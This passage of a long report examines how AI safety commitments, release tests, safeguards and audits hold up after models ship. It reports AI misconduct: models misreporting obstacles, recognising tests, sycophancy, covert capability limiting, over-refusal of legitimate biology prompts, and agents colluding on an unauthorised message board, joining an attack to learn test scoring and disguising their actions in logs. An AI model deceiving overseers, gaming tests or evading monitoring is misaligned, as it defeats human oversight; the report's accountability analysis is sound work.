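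Jackson says OpenAI made the right decision on GPT-6.1 but argues that no private company should make such decisions. A competitor with the same test results might have released the model without needing a regulator's approval.

OpenAI's next release shows why it matters who sets the standard. The company said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while working on the faults, and seven weeks after the cancellation it released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. That is a mild form of deception, and deception was one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. OpenAI may well have fixed the worst of the problem, but without a published limit,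 outsiders can't check whether it held GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard.

Repeated attempts can also make a release test less effective, even if the test stays the same. Suppose Tarn's tests wrongly pass a deceptive model one time in ten. Tarn retrains the model after each failure and tests it again, but never fixes the underlying fault. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept trying until a model passed. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests could pass on its first attempt.

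## What happens to safeguards, staff and testing after release

A release test covers one version of a model, and companies keep changing their models after release. The public evidence does not show a general decline in safeguards once a model is out. Some updates made models clearly less safe and others made them safer, often after public criticism or lawsuits. But very few people outside the companies have tested the same product twice, so a slow decline of the kind Barkett and colleagues describe could easily go unnoticed.

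### Which changes call for new tests

Suppose a developer called Tarn releases a model, Tarn-4, in March. By September, Tarn has trained it further on user feedback and rewritten its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Tarn has also given the model a web browser, loosened its biology filter after researchers complained, and sold the service to a chain of schools. The product is still called Tarn-4, but it is no longer the same system that was tested in March.

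Real products change about as often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The table shows when four companies' frameworks call for new tests.

| Change to the model | Are new tests due? |
|---|---|
| More training, with a large gain in ability | At Amazon, before a major update. At OpenAI, if the gain is unexpectedly large. At Google DeepMind, only if the gain could also undermine the original safety case |
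| More training that mainly changes its personality | Usually not |
| A new system prompt | Usually not |
| New tools, or a looser filter | At OpenAI, if the change is significant and its earlier reports on the model no longer apply |
| Younger or more vulnerable users | Usually not |
| No change, but time has passed | At Microsoft, after six months at most |

The frameworks mostly focus on whether a model has gained a dangerous ability. A change that makes a chatbot flatter its users or ignore their distress usually adds no such ability, so a company can make the change without repeating the tests.

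### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and reinforcing the answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

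Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities, personality and safety, asked experts to try it, and ran a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests mostly covered ways a malicious user could do harm, but also subjects such as suicide and health. No test measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both measured what users liked.

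By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy, but the company had never built a test for it. OpenAI does not seem to have skipped any of its usual checks, so the failure was a gap in the process rather than a decline from an earlier standard.

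OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It appears to have kept that promise in September 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and for exceeding users' instructions.

### Two failures at xAI

A company can cause similar problems without retraining its model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

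On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. Four days later, xAI publicly apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the software around the model. The update had brought in old instructions not to worry about causing offence and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, which led it to give extremist answers to extremist posts.

This comes closer to a broken commitment than the GPT-4o case does. xAI had promised to review changes to Grok's instructions, and two months later one such change caused a worse failure. Either nobody reviewed the update or the review missed the problem, and outsiders cannot tell which.

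The next failure began in late December 2025, when xAI added a feature that made it easy for people on X to edit other users' pictures with Grok. By early January, many were using it to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying customers. In mid-January it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes, but Reuters reporters who tested Grok later that month still often got sexualised images.

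xAI could have found this weakness in an afternoon by asking for such pictures before the launch. Its safety framework would not clearly have required it to, since the framework concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, claiming that it deliberately weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm. If they are right, OpenAI weakened a safeguard after release, when ChatGPT already had many millions of users.

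Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to help users "feel heard and understood" and never to leave the conversation. On 12 February 2025, it allegedly took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. The family says Adam's use of ChatGPT then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

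OpenAI's publications support the dates. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft on 8 May 2024, and OpenAI released a major revision on 12 February 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the revision was meant to let people explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions" while keeping protections against real harm. The revised text (OpenAI, 2025) still gives self-harm instructions as an example of how a model could do harm by simply obeying a user, and says some kinds of request require "refusal or extra caution". A model told to be cautious has more freedom than one told to refuse, so the wording gives the family's claim some support.

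These documents do not show whether ChatGPT's behaviour changed on the same dates. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and two weeks after Adam's death the company released an update that did not follow the section on sycophancy. OpenAI also published no version before May 2024, so the claim about the original rule depends on internal records and on how the early ChatGPT behaved. Adam's use of ChatGPT rose, but that does not prove that a change in the rules caused the rise.

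OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that it was responsible for the teenager's death. It argued that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's first complaint quoted his chats selectively. A chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers in the same conversation, so the number of times ChatGPT recommended help does not settle whether OpenAI was responsible.

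The original complaint alleged reckless indifference by OpenAI, and the amended one alleges intentional misconduct. TIME (2025) reports that the family's lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the case with others about ChatGPT and mental health. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the judge paused the cases until a trial judge could take over, and counts 12 of them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13.

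Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly alleging that it made false claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm or whether doing so contributed to Adam's death.

### Testing the same product twice

Outsiders could check for decline by asking the same service the same questions every few months. Few have done so, and the best example found an improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model to play a user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories, in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders scored good behaviour, such as disagreeing or recommending help, and bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

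The team tested GPT-5 in early October 2025 through OpenAI's API, the connection that software developers use. One of them had run a test in mid-August with the same prompts and model name. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the ratio was roughly the reverse, while GPT-4o had hardly changed.

Kirgis and colleagues do not establish the cause, but a possible cause is an update on 3 October that was meant to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. OpenAI described the update in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published more than three weeks later. Anyone who relied on the August results in the meantime would have had outdated information about a model that had changed a great deal.

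Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often on the ordinary ChatGPT website as through the API. Most researchers use the API because it is cheaper, so they could easily miss a change that affects ordinary users. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (September 2026) audited 17 chatbots through an API with no system prompt, so it could not detect a change in the instructions that a company gives its own app.

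A safeguard can weaken even during a single conversation. On the website, GPT-4o recommended help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, when a user in trouble might need it more. GPT-5 recommended help more often as the conversation went on.

Another experiment suggests that a model can change even when its name includes a fixed date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback. The effect it measured averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. This is possible, but a technical fault could also have produced eight identical zeros. The experiment was also not about safety.

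Most other studies compare a model with its successor, so they can show whether the new model is as safe as the old one, but not whether either became less safe while in use. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave 726 hostile prompts to four models and later to their successors. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers rose from under 3% to about 20% between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5, and from about 5% to 27% between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The newer models also refused less often, which may explain part of the rise. The size of the change is uncertain, partly because the paper elsewhere gives overall increases of only 10% and 8%, which do not match those rates.

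*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) found an improvement across three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of them previews, released between March and June 2025. The last version was about 50 percentage points less likely than the earlier ones to try to persuade people on subjects such as committing violence.

Small declines are much harder to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that several studies of changing models, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, do not state how small a change they could detect. Models' answers also vary by chance. In a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave contradictory answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when researchers repeated a question.

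Suppose Tarn's filter lets through 5% of dangerous requests, and after a year of small changes it lets through 7%. With a test of 200 questions, chance alone can move the result by about three percentage points in either direction, so the increase would probably go unnoticed. Tarn would need about 2,200 questions in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A company with automated tests could easily run that many, but none of the studies above used close to that many different prompts.

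### Safeguards that changed for the better

OpenAI added several protections after release, including the October 2025 update, which it worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. In September it had introduced parental controls and begun testing a system that moves sensitive messages to a more careful model, as Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

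heise's *ChatGPT* reports that the share of good responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm rose from 77% to 91%. The Decoder gives a rise from 27% to 92% for conversations involving psychosis, and from 50% to 97% for users who were becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined what counted as a good response, so these figures are weaker evidence than an outside test. Even so, they agree with the direction of the change that Kirgis and colleagues measured.

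OpenAI's published figures do not show whether GPT-4o was less safe than the models before it, as the Raine family comes close to alleging. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no figures for earlier models and gave some results only as relative changes.

Pressure probably helped bring about the new protections, which followed within weeks of the Raines' lawsuit in August 2025. But OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway, because it wrote when it launched GPT-5, before the lawsuit, that it was working on better safeguards for people in distress.

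Stricter safeguards do not always make a model safer. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 mostly refused 23 prompts that its predecessors had answered, but was no better at catching harmful requests. If Anthropic relaxed those refusals, the change would be adaptation, because the restriction mainly blocked legitimate research.

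Anthropic did change a badly designed restriction in June 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to some requests about building advanced AI, and that users would not know when this happened. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers were furious, including some who usually agree with the company. A scientist who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the restriction had weakened the answer.

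Anthropic partly reversed the policy within about a day, dropping the secrecy but keeping the restriction. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see a notice each time. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that a visible safeguard takes longer to build well because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. The company had chosen the hidden version to release the model quickly, and it apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

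Anthropic replaced the old safeguard with an equivalent one and gave a specific reason for the change, so it counts as adaptation, although the new version may be easier to get around and may block more legitimate work. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether.

### Computing power and staff

Testing and monitoring need staff and computing power, which a company can move to other work without changing its safety framework. OpenAI made the best-known promise of such resources in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was set up to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

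The pledge covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. The team seems not to have received even that. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year into its planned four years. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

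Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI now allege that the unfulfilled pledge was part of a façade of safety. The allegation is unproven, but the basic facts fit the pattern of a promise that brings its benefits early. OpenAI got the publicity and recruits in 2023, and would have had to make sacrifices later, when the team needed chips that other projects could also use.

OpenAI later disbanded two more teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. AGI Readiness had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. The number of teams is a poor measure of effort, though, because people may continue the same work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI has also formed new groups, including a council on well-being and a network of physicians, which it says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) help guide its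 protections.

The company is clearly spending more on some safeguards, since the monitoring it introduced in 2026 takes considerable extra computing power. This is a large and continuing expense, but it does not fulfil the 2023 pledge, which was for research. In October 2026 the company also dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons they dispute, which could make it harder to keep the staff who run such safeguards.

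Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work in 2026, around the time it delayed its training. This meant giving up engineering time that could have gone to the next product. But the company has not adopted GovAI's suggestion of a minimum number of safety staff, so it could return the engineers to their old teams when training resumes without breaking its published policy.

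## Audits and scorecards after release

Outsiders can check on a developer after release by scoring its public documents, auditing whether it followed its own procedures, or testing whether its safeguards work. Suppose a developer, Tarn, promises in its safety framework to test its biology filter every month. Over the next year, Tarn might delete the promise, quietly stop running the test, or keep running it with the same questions while attackers invent new tricks, and no single check would catch all three failures.

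| What happens at Tarn | Scoring documents | Auditing procedures | Attacking the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn deletes the promise but keeps testing | Finds the change | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong |
| Tarn keeps the promise but stops testing | Finds nothing wrong | Finds the breach | Finds a problem only if the filter has got worse |
| Tarn runs an outdated test every month, and new tricks get past the filter | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong | Finds the weakness |

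Much of the published evidence comes from scoring companies' documents, because this costs little and doesn't require the company's permission. Anyone can also test a public chatbot by attacking it, but auditors need the company's permission to see its records.

### What three scorecards found

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

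All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models, but the average score for protecting model weights was just 17%. (The paper gives 22.9% elsewhere, but the individual scores fit 17%.) This contrast is roughly what one would expect if companies keep easy promises better than difficult ones, though the low scores may partly reflect secrecy. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

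Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 363. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed on about 240. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers only the text of safety frameworks. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that copied the best existing clause on each criterion would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score using only clauses that already exist. But some of the best clauses come from companies that are not at the frontier, and the researchers acknowledge that such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to deliver.

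The study assumes that companies will keep their promises. xAI got 75%, the joint highest score, for its commitments to disclose risks publicly, even though it had released Grok 4 without a model card. The study mentions this lapse, but its method does not factor it into the scores. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the broadest of the three. Its seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover both documents and conduct, such as safety incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel found that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause, which is its most direct finding on erosion. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades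 secret, so readers cannot work out how a company got its grade. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open models, for which customers can build their own safety controls.

| Company | Public evidence of keeping White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Strength of framework's wording, 2025 | Experts' overall grade, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
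| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Each column uses different criteria, so the differences across OpenAI's row don't show that its standards collapsed. Wang and colleagues could give a company a point for a modest step in the right direction, while SaferAI compared frameworks with the practices of industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. OpenAI and Anthropic do rank ahead of the others across the scorecards, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI.

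### Which scores can show a decline

Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, so their results cannot show whether any company got better or worse. Scoring them again on the same 30 questions would help, but could miss a practice that had stopped. If Tarn announces a programme to detect insider threats and later closes it, the announcement may still be on its website. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done to meet a commitment six months after making it. Such reports would be easier to compare over time and could show whether the commitment had changed anything.

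SaferAI rescored xAI and Google DeepMind on the same criteria when they revised their frameworks. Both lost marks, xAI partly for weaker promises on outside testing and Google DeepMind partly for vaguer wording on monitoring after release. This is the most direct numerical evidence of erosion in any of the scorecards, but it covers only the wording of two companies' revisions.

The Future of Life Institute repeats its index about twice a year with mostly the same indicators. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F. Meta rose from D to D+, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the same grades. OpenAI's fall may mean very little, because its score was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and one new expert joined the panel, so a company could have lost marks without changing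 anything.

xAI's score fell further, by at least 0.35 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. It had also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. That is a small decline in openness in itself, but it left the experts with less evidence about everything else.

The Midas Project uses a dashboard called Watchtower to record in real time when companies revise their safety policies and when they appear to break them. In at least one case, the Deep Think release, it also asked the company for an explanation. Real-time tracking makes it easier to tell whether a revision came before or after a release, which a scorecard compiled every six months cannot do reliably. It also produces a record of how companies justified themselves at the time.

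Gallagher concludes from this tracking that companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Her examples are serious, but they cannot show how often this happens because she does not count the releases in which companies followed their rules. A fair count would include releases that went ahead on time because the safeguards were ready, as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's training delays later in 2026, which happened after she wrote.

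### Looking inside the company

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a yearly outside review of its procedures, which was one of the strongest audit clauses in the SaferAI study. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it followed its framework. Seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit.

A procedural audit can miss a lot if the auditor checks only some of the records. Suppose Tarn skipped two of its twelve monthly tests. An auditor who checked three months at random would have a 45% chance of finding a gap. To reach the 90% chance of discovery that kept Tarn honest in the earlier example, the auditor would have to check eight months.

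METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally might pursue aims that their developers did not intend. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without humans knowing. The Decoder reports that METR also documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies.

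METR assessed the danger, not whether companies followed their frameworks, so its conclusion does not show that any company broke a promise. But nobody could have reached that conclusion by scoring public documents. The assessment also covered internal use, where companies have tended to promise least. A second assessment with the same methods could show whether the safeguards around these agents were getting stronger or weaker, regardless of what companies wrote in their frameworks.

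Other inside checks have been narrower. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report let outsiders learn how close the company was to its AI research threshold. METR has also tested a safeguard directly by attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. OpenAI has invited outsiders to test its models since GPT-4, and the GPT-5 tests covered areas such as deception and hacking. But OpenAI describes these as pre-release tests, so they can't show what happens to a safeguard a year after release.

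Supporters of "frontier AI auditing" want to make such checks routine. They propose that independent experts use secure access to private information to verify a developer's claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. Gallagher writes that a new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is beginning to build what such audits need. For now, outside experts mostly need the company's invitation to get inside access.

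### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public example of an inside investigation followed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated test would score them.

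The investigators had about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought, far too many to read in the time available. They gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the records METR checked, an agent had successfully disguised at least one of its actions, though only on a small scale. An auditor at Tarn would have a similar problem if the model could edit its own filter's logs.

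METR did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes, which were outside the agreed scope. So its report is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but not of whether OpenAI later kept its promises to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and suggest improvements. Someone would have to check months later whether OpenAI had made those improvements and kept them in place.

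### Who sets the terms

OpenAI chose METR, set the dates the investigation covered, and could remove any private information from the published report. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 in the published one. OpenAI had legitimate secrets to protect, such as details of how it trains its models.

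METR dealt with this partly by publishing a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether the investigators objected to what OpenAI removed. METR made a similar statement in its risk report on the four companies.

OpenAI had first planned to have METR on its premises for only two days. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited the team back twice and provided much more. METR praised it for being "very forthcoming". In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) nevertheless asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood, and accused it of taking steps to limit independent accountability. Access seems to have been generous by the end, but OpenAI could have refused the extra visits.

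METR was also unusually open about its incentives. It said that concern that a report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR took no fee, which removes one source of bias. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more honestly when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. An organisation that takes no money from a company may still depend on it for access.

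Some of METR's other work gave the company more control. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. In the SaferAI study, all twelve companies scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside findings. An evaluator's independence therefore depends on the terms of each engagement, which a company can make less favorable in the next one.

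OpenAI has promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It has good reason to do so, because a badly isolated hacking test can harm other people. But the new rules could also make it harder for outsiders to run the tests they think matter most. The review will have weakened OpenAI's commitments if testers can no longer examine the same risks afterwards.

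An audit may reveal little if the company's standard is weak. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because it wrote the document to be easy to pass. That motive is hard to prove, but SaferAI did find Anthropic's voluntary policy more comprehensive than the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

Audits can penalize companies for making detailed promises. Anthropic found four lapses in the first year of its policy, partly because its rules were precise enough for lapses to be identified. An auditor would struggle to find a breach of NVIDIA's promise to have ways to pause "when necessary". If audit results were published only as passes and failures, NVIDIA might look more reliable than Anthropic, and companies would have another reason to keep their promises vague. An audit is therefore most useful when it reports how demanding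 the rules were as well as whether the company followed them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need employees who will explain the records and point out what is missing. By the start of October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the incident.

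ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and several violations but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

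Korbak did make that link, saying that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their 8 October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They add that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation.

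The other two gave different explanations. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, so that monitors can spot bad behaviour. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

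OpenAI objects to how the researchers handled information, and Korbak says the company objected to how he talked to METR. Both accounts could be true if he shared something that OpenAI thought he should have kept private. The two sides still disagree about whether the rules were clear and whether breaking them justified dismissal. OpenAI has not published its evidence, perhaps partly to protect confidential information, so outsiders cannot settle either question.

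The dismissals may make future audits less effective even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. METR thanked the company's employees for answering questions and collecting data during a very busy period. An employee who does not know why Korbak lost his job might now answer only the question asked, or wait for a lawyer's approval. The letter reports that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, though the people who wrote it have an obvious interest in the dispute. They ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help even if the company's account is entirely correct.

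The three also worry that OpenAI will use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. On 12 September, Sam Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise and its employees feel safe telling evaluators where to look, the evaluators could check next year whether the safeguards OpenAI added after the Hugging Face incident are still running.

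## Approvals that come with conditions

A conditional approval lets a company release a product, operate or restructure if it meets certain duties afterwards. Drug regulators do this when they allow a medicine onto the market before its final trials have finished. A government that attached such conditions can often make a company restore a safeguard that has lapsed, while an outside evaluator can usually only report the lapse.

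Suppose a regulator lets Tarn release Tarn-4 on condition that the company tests the biology filter every month, sends the results within ten days and reports any serious failure within 24 hours. If Tarn misses a test, the regulator may suspend the model. The deadlines make a breach easy to recognise, and the threat of suspension gives Tarn a reason to avoid one.

That threat can be a much stronger deterrent than a fine. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models for 18 days. If a regulator suspended Tarn-4 for that long, and the model brought in a quarter of Tarn's annual revenue of 20 billion dollars, Tarn would lose about 247 million dollars. Even with a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected loss would be about 123 million, slightly more than the 115 million Tarn stood to gain by skipping six weeks of tests in the earlier example.

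This only works if someone reads the reports and the regulator is willing to act on them. A year after release, hospitals and banks may have built Tarn-4 into their systems, and suspending it would hurt them as well as Tarn. If the regulator would suspend the model in only one case in five, the expected loss falls to about 25 million dollars.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful AI models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order stated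 that its section on these models did not authorize mandatory licensing. It did not change the government's existing powers over exports, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations defending computer systems. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

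The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as a minor one that got the model to point out some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit. But administration officials said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

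Outsiders could not judge who was right because the government published neither the directive nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged Commerce to explain the threat and the steps needed to deal with it. At that point Anthropic had lost permission to sell a product without having broken any published condition, which is unusual for a company under a regulator's order.

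The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the Trump administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If a court agrees that Commerce exceeded its powers, companies will have less reason to fear a second directive.

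### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

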